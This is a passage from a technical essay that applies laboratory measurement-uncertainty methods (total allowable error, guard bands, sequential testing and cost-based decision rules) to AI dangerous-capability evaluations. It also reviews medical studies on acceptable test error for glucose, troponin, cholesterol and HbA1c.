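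Defenders of total error reply that bias persists in practice, even if theory requires eliminating it. Westgard and Westgard describe healthcare networks whose electronic records mix results from different methods without saying which method produced each one. Even Sandberg and colleagues, who say a significant bias should ideally be eliminated, acknowledge that for many tests laboratories often fail to eliminate it. If a bias remains and the uncertainty calculation leaves it out, the stated uncertainty is too small.

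This can happen in a laboratory that follows the rules. *Evaluation of Measurement Uncertainty in Clinical Chemistry* (Wadhwa, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) estimated the uncertainty of 31 tests at a hospital laboratory in India, using a formula that included a term for bias correction. The laboratory made no corrections because external checks had shown no medically significant bias, so the term dropped out. That may have been reasonable, but the stated uncertainty left out any smaller bias that remained.

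The EFLM task group concluded that the two approaches were complementary, an outcome Westgard and colleagues call a "détente". In Oosterhuis's summary of the group's view, measurement uncertainty suits patients' results, while total error suits quality control, where a sample has a target value and the laboratory can calculate the actual error.

AI evaluations fit neither side of this division well. An AI model has no target value from which to calculate error, and evaluators lack the reference they would need to correct bias with confidence. The developer still has to decide from one score that contains both bias and imprecision, which was the situation that led to the concept of total error in 1974.

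### The error budget

An error budget divides the allowable error among its sources. In a blood test, uncertainty enters when a reference material is assigned a value, when a manufacturer uses that material to set the values of calibrators, and when a laboratory uses the calibrators to adjust its instrument. An error in the reference value affects every laboratory that depends on it, and no laboratory can reduce that error by repeating its own measurements.

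Panteghini and colleagues describe a rule that Braga and coauthors presented at the Milan conference. It limits the uncertainty from references to a third of the uncertainty allowed in patients' results. If the allowable uncertainty for calcium is 0.9%, the reference can contribute up to 0.3%. Since independent uncertainties combine as squares, this leaves √(0.9² − 0.3²), or about 0.85%, for the manufacturer and the laboratory. A reference at the limit therefore reduces the uncertainty available to them by only about 6%.

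### Ten points of allowable error in an AI score

The formula comes from laboratory practice, and applying it to AI is an inference. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a developer requires safeguards at a score of 50 and accepts a 5% chance that an AI model with a true score of 60 will score below 50. The allowable error is 10 points. If the evaluation has a downward bias of 4 points, 6 points are left for random error, so the standard deviation σ can be at most 6/1.65, or about 3.6 points. With σ at that limit, the model's scores would centre on 56, and 5% of them would fall below 50.

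The next table repeats the calculation for other biases. The number of tasks comes from the standard error of a proportion at p = 0.5, assuming independent tasks.

| Downward bias (points) | Left for random error (points) | Largest σ (points) | Tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6.1 | about 70 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.6 | about 190 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.2 | about 1,700 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

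The first 4 points of bias nearly triple the number of tasks needed, and the next 4 multiply it by nine. Once bias is large, reducing it is likely to take less work than writing more tasks.

When the concern is missing a threshold crossing, only downward bias counts against the allowable error. Leaked tasks may raise the score, but a developer who relied on that to offset weak elicitation would need to know the size of both effects. Under the stricter laboratory convention of Westgard and colleagues, bias in either direction reduces the amount of imprecision allowed.

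An evaluation with a bias of 4 and a σ of 3.6 has no margin for new problems. If a broken tool lowered scores by one more point, the chance of a missed crossing would rise from 5% to about 8%. The four-standard-deviation rule would require a σ of 1.5 and about 1,100 tasks. Laboratories have more reason to keep that margin because they run the same method every day and may not notice a drift at once. A developer that tests rarely could instead check its tools before each evaluation.

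### Bias of unknown size

If the developer knew that weak elicitation had lowered the score by 4 points, it could add 4 points and keep the full 10 for scatter. An AI evaluator has no reference to measure the bias against, but it can elicit the same model more thoroughly and see how far the score rises. A rise of 4 points, if scatter couldn't explain it, suggests that the first score was at least 4 points too low. It doesn't show how much more the score would rise with better prompts or tools, so the correction covers only the part of the bias that the evaluator has found.

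The comparison has its own uncertainty. If σ can be at most 3.6 points, an analogue of the one-third rule would limit the uncertainty of the stronger reference run to 1.2 points. Meeting that limit would take about 1,700 tasks if the run used a fresh set. It would take fewer if both versions ran on the same tasks, because much of the uncertainty from task selection would cancel out.

Testers can treat the error left by an inexact bias correction as measurement uncertainty, but this depends on a believable range for the bias. Suppose they think that weak elicitation has lowered the score by 0 to 8 points, with every value equally likely. They add 4 points and treat the remaining bias as an uncertainty of 8/√12, or 2.3 points. Combining this with a σ of 3.6 gives 4.3 points, and 1.65 times 4.3 is about 7.1, well within the allowable 10. But if elicitation has really lowered the score by 14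 points, the corrected scores are still 10 points too low, and the evaluation would miss half of the AI models with a true score of 60.

The developer therefore needs an allowance for the bias that may remain after any correction. Its size is a judgement about how much better someone else could elicit the model, and the developer should state it openly. If the total allowable error is 10 points and the testers can't rule out a remaining bias of 8, they have 2 points left for scatter. If they can't rule out a bias of 10, the evaluation can't justify going without safeguards, however many tasks it includes.

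Evaluators can measure some of this hidden bias as random variation. Oosterhuis and colleagues note that the error from recalibrating an instrument looks like bias within a day but looks random over months of recalibrations. Similarly, if several teams independently elicited the same AI model's capabilities, the differences between their scores would show how much the result depended on the team, and the evaluator could include that variation in σ. Bias from any weakness common to all the teams would remain in b.

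## How required precision depends on distance from the threshold

A total allowable error of 10 points is small enough for a developer who wants to catch AI models with a true score of 60 when the threshold is 50, but far too large for one who wants to catch models with a true score of 52. The normal distribution gives a formula for how much more precise the evaluation must be as the gap between the true score and the threshold narrows. In the AI examples that follow, the scores, costs and biases are invented, and the other figures are calculated from them.

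### The chance of a missed crossing

Take a model whose true score is d points above the threshold T, and an evaluation with a downward bias of b points. (A positive b here means that scores come out too low.) Repeated scores would centre on T + d − b and scatter around that centre with standard deviation σ. The developer misses the crossing when a score falls below T, which is (d − b)/σ standard deviations below the centre. Therefore

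chance of a missed crossing = Φ(−(d − b)/σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. For example, Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−1.645) is 5%.

For a given σ, the chance of missing a model above the threshold depends only on the gap minus the downward bias. If an evaluation scores models 6 points too low on average, it is as likely to miss a model 10 points above the threshold as an unbiased evaluation is to miss one 4 points above. With a σ of 5, that chance is 21%.

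For a model d points below the threshold T, the chance of a false alarm is Φ(−(d + b)/σ), so a downward bias b makes false alarms rarer. With the same bias and σ, a model 4 points below T would set off a false alarm only 2% of the time. A developer who judged the evaluation by its false alarms would think it was working very well.

### How many tasks a given gap requires

If the developer accepts a 5% chance of a miss, (d − b)/σ must be at least 1.645. The largest permitted σ is then (d − b)/z, with z = 1.645. Substituting the standard error of a proportion gives the number of independent tasks:

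n = z² × p(1 − p)/(d − b)²

with d and b written as fractions, so that 5 points is 0.05. The table uses p = 0.5, where a score is hardest to pin down.

| Gap d (points) | Largest σ with no bias (points) | Tasks needed with no bias | Tasks needed with a downward bias of 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12.2 | 17 | 27 |
| 10 | 6.1 | 68 | 188 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 271 | about 6,800 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1,692 | no number is enough |

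Halving the gap to the threshold halves the permitted σ, which requires four times as many tasks. A gap one tenth as wide requires a hundred times as many. By comparison, reducing the chance of a miss from 5% to 1% only doubles the number of tasks.

These numbers assume independent tasks. Miller found that grouped questions tripled the standard error on one reading test, and an effect of that size would raise the requirement from 271 tasks to about 2,500. Detecting the same gap takes fewer tasks when the threshold is far from 50%. Near a threshold of 10%, where p(1 − p) is only 0.09, about 100 tasks are enough for a 5-point gap. But 5 points is half of that threshold, and detecting a 1-point gap there would take about 2,400 tasks.

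The normal approximation is also less reliable for the first row of the table. Pilditch (2026) points out in *Knowing When to Stop*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, that conventional standard errors and confidence intervals assume large samples. With 17 tasks, scores can only move in steps of about 6 points. For a model with a true score of 70, the exact chance of scoring below 50 is 2.6% with 16 tasks, 4.0% with 17 and 2.1% with 18, so adding a task can make the evaluation worse. At around 271 tasks, one more or less changes the chance by only about half a percentage point. For very small suites, evaluators should calculate the chance from the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of each possible number of solved tasks.

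### A coin toss at the threshold

As the gap shrinks towards zero, the number of tasks needed grows without limit. At zero gap, with no bias, the formula gives Φ(0), or 50%, whatever σ is. More tasks bring the scores closer to T, but about half the scores still fall below it.

Two independent researchers, Jiang and Yang (2026), prove the equivalent result for factories in *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval*. Manufacturers often approve a production process if its capability index, which measures how comfortably the output stays within specification, reaches a fixed value such as 1.33. They typically estimate the index from 20 to 50 measurements. Jiang and Yang show that the chance of approval approaches Φ(gap/σ) as the sample grows, where σ is the standard error of the estimated index. For a process exactly at the threshold, the chance approaches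 one half.

Their proof requires errors that become normally distributed in large samples, and it excludes processes centred exactly between their two specification limits. The result should carry over to an AI score averaged over many independent tasks, because its errors meet the first condition and it has only one threshold, so the exclusion doesn't apply. A small complication is that a score exactly at T triggers safeguards. With 100 tasks and T set at 50, a model whose true score is 50 would therefore trigger them 54% of the time, slightly more than half.

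Jiang and Yang took 880 measured dimensions of manufactured parts, each with 32 measurements, and resampled every set 5,000 times. For the median dimension, resampling never reversed the factory decision, but for about 8% of dimensions it did so more than a fifth of the time. An AI developer can't count on every decision being as stable as most of these, because successive models that improve gradually will pass close to the threshold at some point.

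The developer therefore has to choose the smallest gap between a model's true score and the threshold that is worth detecting, and accept that luck will partly decide the result for any model closer than that. Without such a limit, a developer who makes the evaluation more precise as scores approach the threshold would keep adding tasks forever for a model exactly at the threshold, and its measured score would still be about equally likely to fall on either side.

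Missing about half of the models that are barely above the threshold T is easier to accept if harm rises gradually. Suppose the harm from a missed crossing is proportional to d, the model's distance above T. The expected harm is then proportional to d × Φ(−d/σ), where σ is the standard error of the score. This is zero at the threshold and largest about 0.75σ above it. With a σ of 5 points, the worst case is a model nearly 4 points above T, which the evaluation would miss 23% of the time. The expected harm at that point is proportional to σ, so quadrupling the number of tasks halves it. But if harm jumps at T, perhaps because an attack becomes practical at that success rate, a model barely above T is as dangerous as one well above it. A roughly 50% chance of missing that model is then a poor basis for deciding on safeguards, and adding tasks won't fix it.

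### Estimating the gap from a noisy score

The formulas use the gap between the threshold and the model's true score, but the developer has only an observed score. Using the observed gap instead is circular, because the further bad luck pushes a score below the threshold, the less further testing seems necessary. Suppose the threshold is 50 and a model with a true score of 52 takes a 68-task evaluation. It has about a 2% chance of scoring 40 or lower. A developer who saw a 40 would infer a gap of 10, look up the number of tasks for that gap, and conclude that 68 had been enough.

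The simplest solution is to base the number of tasks on the smallest gap worth detecting, not the gap in the results. If the smallest gap worth detecting is 5 points, the developer runs 271 tasks regardless of how the first few dozen turn out. This wastes effort on models far from the threshold, but it keeps the error rate at its planned level.

Another solution is to calculate the probability that the model has crossed, given its score. In *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), Jiang and Yang do this for factory processes. Adapted to an AI score S, their formula is

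probability of having crossed = Φ((S + b − T)/σ)

For an unbiased score of 46 from 100 tasks, this gives the 21% found earlier. The formula doesn't need the true gap, because it accounts for every gap consistent with the score, but it assumes that every true score was equally plausible beforehand. Jiang and Yang warn that it can be inaccurate for small samples, and they train a statistical model to correct it using other features of the process. AI developers have too few models near thresholds to train such a correction.

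Earlier evidence can considerably change the estimated probability that a model has crossed the threshold. Suppose that, before testing, the developer expected a true score of about 30, with a standard deviation of 10. Combining this with the measured score of 46 gives a best estimate of 42.8 with a standard deviation of 4.5, so the probability of having crossed falls from 21% to about 5%. The lower probability is right if the expectation was sound. But if the new training method produced a sudden jump in ability, the expectation would hide the jump that the evaluation was meant to detect. A developer could reasonably let results from earlier models raise its estimate of the risk but not lower it.

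### Deriving the error rate from costs

The 5% error rate is only a convention. The developer can derive its own rate from the costs of the two mistakes.

Let π be the probability that the model has crossed. Without safeguards, the expected cost is π times the cost of a missed crossing. With safeguards, it is (1 − π) times the cost of a false alarm. Safeguards are cheaper when

π > cost of a false alarm/(cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed crossing)

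Jiang and Yang give the same rule for approving a process, citing standard decision theory. If a missed crossing is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act when π exceeds 1/21, or 4.8%.

At a ratio of 10 to 1, a score of 46 from 400 tasks was just good enough to go without safeguards. At 20 to 1, going without them is too risky with the same result, because there is a 5.5% chance that the model has crossed the threshold. The developer could add safeguards or run more tasks. About 435 tasks in total would be enough to go without safeguards if the score stayed at 46.

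The next table shows the lowest score that would trigger safeguards at several cost ratios, assuming no bias and no useful expectation beforehand.

| Cost of a missed crossing relative to a false alarm | Act if π exceeds | Trigger score with 100 tasks | Trigger score with 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 5 to 1 | 17% | 45.2 | 47.6 |
| 10 to 1 | 9.1% | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| 20 to 1 | 4.8% | 41.7 | 45.8 |
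| 100 to 1 | 1.0% | 38.3 | 44.2 |

The rule can be useful even though nobody can reliably estimate the harm from releasing a dangerous model without safeguards, because the trigger score is not very sensitive to the ratio. With 400 tasks, raising the ratio from 20:1 to 100:1 lowers the trigger score by only 1.6 points. Two people whose estimates of the harm differ fivefold could therefore still agree on whether most scores should trigger safeguards. The rule is less helpful if one of them thinks the harm could be thousands of times greater, or if the harm depends heavily on how far above the threshold the model is.

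The cost rule limits π, the chance that a model has crossed the threshold given its score, whereas the earlier formula behind the sample-size table limits the chance that a model with a known gap gets a low score. The two give similar numbers at a cost ratio of 20 to 1 because their limits, 4.8% and 5%, happen to be close.

### Guard bands

A developer that acts at 41.7 when the threshold is 50 is using a guard band. *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a JCGM guide republished by the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), explains how industry uses guard bands when deciding whether a measured item meets its specification.

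The guide's most basic rule is simple acceptance, in which an inspector passes an item whenever its measured value is within the limit. Close to the limit, the chance of a wrong decision can be as high as 50%, so users of this rule usually also cap the measurement uncertainty. For example, one cap used when officials verify measuring instruments limits twice the standard uncertainty to a third of the largest permissible error. An AI developer that adds safeguards only when the score reaches T is also using simple acceptance and would need a similar cap.

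With a guard band, the inspector moves the cut-off away from the limit, in a direction that depends on which mistake is worse. Under guarded acceptance, an item must be inside the limit by some margin to pass. An international standard for manufactured parts sets the margin at two standard uncertainties by default, which keeps the chance of passing a bad part to 2.3% or less. Under guarded rejection, the inspector needs strong evidence before acting against someone. OIML describes a police radar with a standard uncertainty of 2%. To be 99.9% sure that a driver has exceeded a limit of 100 km/h, the police need a reading of about 107 km/h.

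In a similar case from food safety, *Donkey Milk Quality and Safety* (Marino, Schadt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a provisional limit of 61 units for an enzyme that shows whether heating has properly pasteurised the milk. To allow for measurement uncertainty, it counts only values below 50 as fully negative.

Missing a crossing is worse than adding unnecessary safeguards, so a developer should use guarded acceptance, which treats a model as below the threshold T only if its score is below T by a set margin, called the guard band. If the developer accepts a 5% chance of missing a model exactly at T, an unbiased evaluation needs a guard band of 1.645σ. Without a guard band, that chance would be 50%. The tradeoff is that some models get safeguards they don't need, as the table shows.

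| Tasks | Guard band (points) | Trigger score | Chance that a true score of 45 triggers safeguards | Chance that a true score of 40 triggers safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.2 | 41.8 | 74% | 36% |
| 400 | 4.1 | 45.9 | 36% | 1% |
| 1,600 | 2.1 | 47.9 | 1% | under 0.1% |

The risk of missing a model at the threshold is 5% in every row, so a developer with a small suite can be as safe as one with a large suite, but it will add safeguards earlier and more often. That gives the developer a commercial reason to make its evaluation more precise, whereas under simple acceptance a noisy evaluation might let it skip safeguards by luck.

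Manufacturers face the same trade-off. In an OIML example, a machine makes 100 resistors, 10 of which are outside the specification. Inspection with a small guard band lets through only one of the 10 bad resistors, but it also rejects seven good ones, nearly half of all the resistors it rejects. Jiang and Yang calculate that, for a sample of 32, limiting the risk at the threshold to 5% would require raising the approval value from 1.33 to about 1.62. They present the higher figure as a measure of how much risk the usual rule conceals, and don't recommend that every manufacturer adopt it.

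A guard band protects only against the errors counted when its width was set. Drug-quality laboratories, for example, usually estimate the uncertainty of the analysis but leave out the variation between one tablet or dose and the next. In *Top-down evaluation of measurement uncertainty from validation data including sampling* (2026), Ijiri and Lourenço included that variation for two medicines and compared the resulting uncertainty with a target of 3.2%, which they derived from the product specification. The ibuprofen test met the target at 3.1%, but the furosemide test missed it at 3.4%. Repeated analysis of the same prepared sample would have revealed little of this uncertainty, because variation between repeat analyses contributed only marginally.

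Rerunning the same AI tasks has the same weakness. Averages of many reruns would show almost no variation, so a developer who looked only at that variation might set a guard band close to zero. For the 100-task suite in Miller's worked example, the guard band should be nearly 5 points.

The guard band must also allow for bias. OIML assumes that the user has already corrected all significant systematic effects, which an AI evaluator can't guarantee. If the testers can't rule out a remaining downward bias of 4 points, the band becomes 4 + 1.645σ. With 100 tasks it is 12.2 points, and no number of tasks can bring it below 4. An AI developer's safety margin serves as a guard band only if it covers both bias and random error.

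### Testing until the evidence suffices

A test with a fixed sample size uses as many tasks on a model that solves almost nothing as on one close to the threshold. A sequential test stops once the evidence is strong enough. During the Second World War, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out a rule for when to stop.

The developer first chooses two true scores that the test should tell apart, such as 45 and 55 for a threshold of 50 and a smallest gap of 5. After each task, the tester calculates how probable the results so far would be for a model at 55, divided by how probable they would be for a model at 45. A solved task multiplies this ratio by 55/45, and a failed task multiplies it by 45/55. Let α be the acceptable chance of a false alarm for a model at 45, and β the acceptable chance of missing a model at 55. Wald's rule is:

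- if the ratio reaches (1 − β)/α, stop and conclude that the model has crossed
- if it falls to β/(1 − α), stop and conclude that it has not
- otherwise, run another task

With both error rates at 5%, the limits are 19 and 1/19. Solved and failed tasks change the ratio by equal and opposite steps, so the tester can count each kind and stop when the two counts differ by 15.

| True score | Average number of tasks | Chance of concluding that the model has crossed |
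|---|---|---|
| 20 | 25 | under 0.1% |
| 40 | 75 | 0.2% |
| 45 | 136 | 5% |
| 50 | 225 | 50% |
| 55 | 136 | 95% |

A fixed test would use 271 tasks in every row. The sequential test needs about half as many for a true score of 45 or 55, and far fewer for a model at 20. It also avoids the circularity of having to guess the gap in order to choose the sample size. At a true score of 50, it is still equally likely to put the model above or below the threshold, and a single run may take many more than 225 tasks. The developer therefore needs to set a maximum number of tasks, and should add safeguards if the test reaches it without a conclusion. Bias is as harmful as before. If weak elicitation lowers scores by 5 points, a model at 55 scores like one at 50, and the test wrongly puts it below the threshold half the time.

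The two error rates can differ. If the developer allows a 1% chance of a missed crossing and a 10% chance of a false alarm, they conclude that the model has crossed the threshold when solved tasks outnumber failed tasks by 12. They conclude that it has not crossed only when failed tasks outnumber solved tasks by 23.

Checking results as they arrive is safe only because Wald's limits account for the repeated checks. A tester without those limits might run 100 tasks at a time and stop as soon as the score is more than 1.645 standard errors below T. For an unbiased model exactly at T, one check would wrongly clear it 5% of the time. With up to five checks, the chance is about 13%, and with no limit on the number of checks, the tester will eventually clear the model. The chance grows because scores drift up and down as results come in, and this tester stops at a large enough dip but never at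 a rise.

Confidence intervals in AI evaluation have the same problem. *CELEUS* (2026), which proposes a method for testing language models with fewer tasks, warns that a 95% interval may contain the true score less than 95% of the time if testers keep updating it and use it to decide when to stop. Its solution works like a series of bets. The tester starts with a stake of 1 and bets at fair odds against a claim, such as "this model's true score is 50". If the claim is true, the bets make no money on average, so the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. The tester can therefore check after every task and reject the claim if the stake reaches 20. Wald's ratio is one example of such a stake.

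Testing every possible score in this way produces an interval that remains valid no matter when the tester stops. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) builds such intervals, called confidence sequences, for evaluations scored as right or wrong. For a safeguard decision, the tester could stop once the whole interval is above or below T.

*CELEUS* reports experiments in which its method reached the target precision with 54–62% fewer tasks than the alternatives. But choosing tasks cleverly from a fixed bank can't make up for a small bank, because the method adds a separate allowance for the difference between the bank and the wider population of tasks. With 1,000 tasks in the bank and half of a 5% error rate set aside for this difference, the allowance is 4.7 points in each direction, even if the model attempts every task. The formula is deliberately cautious, but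 a developer trying to detect a 2-point gap would still need a larger bank.

Pilditch's software, optstop, instead stops testing when the estimate is precise enough, by default when a 97% credible interval (the Bayesian counterpart of a confidence interval) is narrower than a width the user chooses. Across nine test settings with about 200 tasks and 10 attempts at each, stopping at a width of 5 points avoided between 57% and 97% of the planned attempts. The average score changed by only 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Scores in the middle of the range needed the most attempts because results vary most there.

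Stopping at a fixed interval width makes sense for a published score, but less so for a safeguard decision. If the threshold is 50, an interval from 10 to 25 is precise enough to act on, even though it is three times as wide as the rule allows. An interval from 48 to 52 satisfies the rule but doesn't show which side of the threshold the score is on. The rule also doesn't account for whether failing to trigger safeguards is worse than triggering them unnecessarily. Pilditch does add some caution for very low scores. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the software multiplies the interval's width by five before applying the stopping rule, so that testing continues long enough to catch rare successes. A safeguard evaluation could apply similar caution to scores near its threshold.

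Pilditch's Bayesian approach calculates the probability that a model has crossed the threshold from the test results and the tester's prior beliefs, regardless of why the tester stopped testing. If those beliefs are accurate, the probabilities are right on average over many models. The betting approach limits the error for each possible true score, whatever the tester believed. A developer with a single model near the threshold, and an interest in believing it safe, has good reason to prefer the betting approach.

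All of these methods depend on the order of the tasks. If the easy ones come first, early results will overstate the model's ability, and if the hard ones come first, the test may clear the model too soon. Pilditch recommends shuffling the tasks.

### When more precision is worth nothing

OIML advises weighing the cost of a more precise measurement against the benefit of knowing the true value more accurately. In one of its examples, a measuring system with a fifth of the uncertainty cuts the risk of passing a bad item from about 0.1% to 0.04%, and the risk of rejecting a good one from 1.5% to 0.07%. Whether the better system is worth its price depends on how much the avoided mistakes would have cost. Decision theorists call the benefit of better knowledge the value of information, which is zero if no plausible result would change the action.

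Suppose a model solves 15 of 100 tasks and the developer could extend the suite to 400, where the trigger score at a 20 to 1 cost ratio is 45.8%. To reach that score, the model would have to solve 56% of the remaining 300 tasks. This will not happen if both sets are random draws from the same population, so the extra tasks have no value for this decision. The same is true if the model solves 80 of the first 100, because its score on the rest would have to fall to about 34% before the developer could drop the safeguards.

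If a model scores 46 from 100 tasks, there is a 21% chance that it has crossed the threshold, so at 20 to 1 the developer should add safeguards. There is a 79% chance that those safeguards are unnecessary, so even a perfect evaluation could save no more than 0.79 of a false alarm on average. Extending the suite to 400 tasks has about a 48% chance of showing that the developer can do without safeguards. After allowing for the small risk that this conclusion would be wrong, the extra tasks are worth about 0.4 of a false alarm. If unnecessary safeguards would cost the developer $1 million, it should be willing to spend up to about $400,000 on the extra tasks.

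A smaller standard error also doesn't help with the safeguard decision if the developer will keep its existing safeguards on the new model whatever the score, or if its testers can't rule out a bias as large as the gap between the score and the threshold.

For the model that scored 15, the remaining doubt is about elicitation. If a skilled team with better tools might raise the score to 45, the developer should spend its money on that team rather than on another 300 tasks.

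## Medical evidence: simulations, clinician surveys and outcome trials

The ideal study of test quality would randomly assign patients to have their blood measured by a precise method or a noisier one, then compare the two groups' health. Nobody appears to have run such a trial for any laboratory test. Loh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Setting analytical performance specifications using HbA1c as a model measurand*, found none even for HbA1c, a blood-sugar test with unusually strong evidence behind it. They point out that knowingly giving patients a worse test could harm them. A laboratory would also have to maintain several versions of the test and make sure each patient always got the same one.

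A trial might not isolate the effect of a test's precision, because tests affect health only through the treatment that follows. A more precise test does no good if a doctor orders it for the wrong patient or too late. A less precise test in a remote clinic can do more good than a more precise one in a distant laboratory, because treatment can start sooner.

Specialists disagree on what counts as an outcome. Some count the test result itself and others the start of treatment. Bossuyt (2026) observes in *Frameworks of health outcomes for performance specifications in laboratory medicine* that most studies so far have used proxies such as diagnoses instead of patients' health. Model 1a therefore remains an aspiration, and the available evidence comes from the indirect studies of model 1b.

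### The three steps of an indirect study

Smith, Shinkins and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a framework for outcome-based analytical performance specifications*, reviewed 82 studies that estimated the effects of measurement error indirectly. Most examined how error changes diagnoses, and only nine considered costs. Despite their different methods, the studies had three steps in common:

1. Assign each patient a true value.
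2. Add bias and random error to produce a measured value.
3. Compare the decisions that the two values would lead to, and count the differences.

For the second step, the most flexible approach is a formula called an error model. A typical one is

measured value = true value + (true value × CV × Z) + bias

where CV is the coefficient of variation, which states imprecision as a percentage of the true value, and Z is a random draw from a standard normal distribution. Suppose a patient's true blood glucose is 150 mg/dL, the meter has a CV of 5% and a bias of +3, and the draw is −1.2. The measured value is 150 − 9 + 3, or 144. A computer repeats this perhaps 10,000 times for one combination of bias and imprecision, then moves on to the next combination.

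The results show which combinations of bias and imprecision are acceptable. In an example from Smith and colleagues, healthy people have an average value of 30 with a standard deviation of 5, and people with a disease have an average of 60 with a standard deviation of 10. The test must detect at least 90% of people with the disease (sensitivity) and clear at least 80% of healthy people (specificity). It can meet both requirements with up to 20% imprecision if it has no bias, or with a bias anywhere from −8 to +6 if it has no imprecision. A cut-off of 40 roughly reproduces these limits, and calculating from the same inputs gives a limit of about 13% imprecision when the bias is −4.

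The first step is the weakest because many studies take their "true" values from real measurements, which already contain error. A few of the studies that Smith and colleagues reviewed tried to remove this error. For example, if measured values have a standard deviation of 10 and the test's error has a standard deviation of 3, the true values should have a standard deviation of √(10² − 3²), or about 9.5. This correction works only if researchers know the size of the original error, and most studies assumed that their starting values were correct.

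Bias is a further problem because it has to be measured against a reference. The bias that matters for a decision is the difference between today's test and the one researchers used to set the decision limit, and for some limits that older test no longer exists.

### Simulations of glucose, troponin and cholesterol tests

People with diabetes often choose their insulin dose from a chart that divides blood glucose into ranges. In 2001, Boyd and Bruns simulated how often errors in a glucose meter would lead to the wrong dose. Smith and colleagues credit this as the first such study to write out the error model as a mathematical function.

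A hypothetical dosing chart shows why dosing is so sensitive to measurement error. Suppose the dose changes at 150 and again at 200 mg/dL, and patients' true values are spread evenly between those limits. An unbiased meter with a CV of 5% would put about 14% of these patients in the wrong range, and one with a CV of 10% would misplace about 28%. Most of the misplaced patients would have true values close to a limit, and nearly all would be off by a single step on the chart.

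*Glucose Meter Performance Criteria for Tight Glycemic Control Estimated by Simulation Modeling* (Karon, Boyd and Klee, 2010) used simulation and 29,920 glucose values to relate meter performance to errors in insulin dose for hospital patients whose glucose doctors try to keep within a narrow range. Other researchers have extended such models to health, by simulating how the body responds to the insulin, and then to costs. These longer models need data on treatment as well as measurement, and each added step requires more assumptions.

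Some medical decisions are much less sensitive to measurement error. Troponin is a protein that damaged heart muscle releases into the blood, and emergency departments measure it to decide whether a patient with chest pain may be having a heart attack. Panteghini chose it as a practical example of model 1b. In *Determination of Clinically Acceptable Analytical Variation of Cardiac Troponin at Decision Thresholds*, Pickering, Kavsak and colleagues (2024) created datasets of a million simulated patients from the records of real ones. They varied the troponin results for two commercial tests by 0.5 to 3 ng/L around the low-risk threshold of 5 ng/L.

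Even the largest of these variations, more than half the threshold, changed sensitivity by less than 0.3 percentage points. The main drawback was that the share of patients who qualified as low risk fell, from 30% to 29% with one test and from 53% to 44% with the other. Pickering and colleagues also varied results by 2% to 20% around the upper limit of the healthy range. Sensitivity did not change, and the share of positive results that were correct fell by less than 3%.

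This is probably because few patients with a heart attack have a troponin level close to 5 ng/L. The threshold is low enough that measurement error mostly affects patients who are not having a heart attack, so extra error causes more unnecessary follow-up but very few additional missed heart attacks.

Decision limits can also change after laboratories have agreed on a specification. A US expert programme allowed tests for LDL cholesterol an imprecision of 4%, a bias of 4% and a total error of 12%. These allowances were meant for decision limits of 2.6 and 4.9 mmol/L, but European guidelines now set treatment goals of 1.8 for patients at high risk and 1.4 for those at very high risk. Cole and coauthors used a model to show that calculated LDL cholesterol results meeting the old specification could place up to 10% of patients in the wrong risk group. They proposed reducing the limits on bias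 and imprecision to 3% each. The improvement in their model was modest, and reducing bias helped more than reducing imprecision.

That difference also appears in a simple calculation. If patients are spread evenly around a decision limit, the number on the wrong side is proportional to the average size of the error, regardless of direction. When bias and imprecision are both 4%, cutting the bias to 3% reduces misclassifications by 13%, while cutting the imprecision to 3% reduces them by 9%. Bias also changes the total number of people treated, whereas imprecision moves similar numbers across the limit in each direction.

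### The same error in different populations

The number of wrong decisions depends on how many people are near the limit. Loh and colleagues illustrate this with three years of HbA1c results from an Australian laboratory. They included only patients with a single result, assuming that doctors had ordered those tests for diagnosis. The results are given as a percentage of haemoglobin. The limit for diabetes is 6.5%, or 48 mmol/mol in the units used earlier.

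At the pre-diabetes limit of 5.5%, 45% of patients had a result high enough to be flagged. A bias of 0.2 changed that share to 31% or 62%, depending on its direction. At the diabetes limit of 6.5%, a larger bias of 0.3 changed the share only from 12% to 10% or 15%. The pre-diabetes limit is near the middle of the patients' results, so a small shift moves many patients across it.

The same misclassification rate can allow very different amounts of bias for different tests. The usual bias limit under model 2 raises the share of healthy people above the reference range by 1.9 percentage points. In 2025, researchers applied this 1.9% criterion to data from the US National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey (NHANES). They selected 879 apparently healthy adults, calculated reference limits for 14 common blood tests, and added bias until 1.9% of people changed category. The table shows four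 of the tests.

| Test | Bias limit from biological variation | Bias that reclassifies 1.9% at the lower limit | Bias that reclassifies 1.9% at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium | 1.6% | −2.5% | 0.4% |
| Albumin | 1.2% | −1.1% | 0.2% |
| Creatinine (men) | 4.2% | −4.5% | 3.8% |
| Alanine aminotransferase (a liver enzyme) | 9.3% | −15.6% | 9.3% |

The formula for biological variation assumes a symmetrical bell curve, but real results are often skewed. For potassium, the allowable bias is six times as large at the lower end as at the upper end. The researchers suggest using the limit for whichever end matters more to the diagnosis. They caution that their figures are illustrations, not recommended specifications, partly because the 1.9% is a convention.

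### Asking clinicians how much error they accept

A simulation can show how many decisions would be wrong, but someone has to choose an acceptable number. Than and coauthors asked emergency physicians in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand what risk of missing a major cardiac event within 30 days of discharge was acceptable in patients with chest pain. They received replies from 1,029 physicians.

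Forty percent of respondents would accept a miss rate of 1% or more, and 55% would accept 0.5% or more, so the median answer was at least 0.5% but below 1%. Than and coauthors concluded that clinicians may expect a diagnostic strategy to have a sensitivity of at least 99%.

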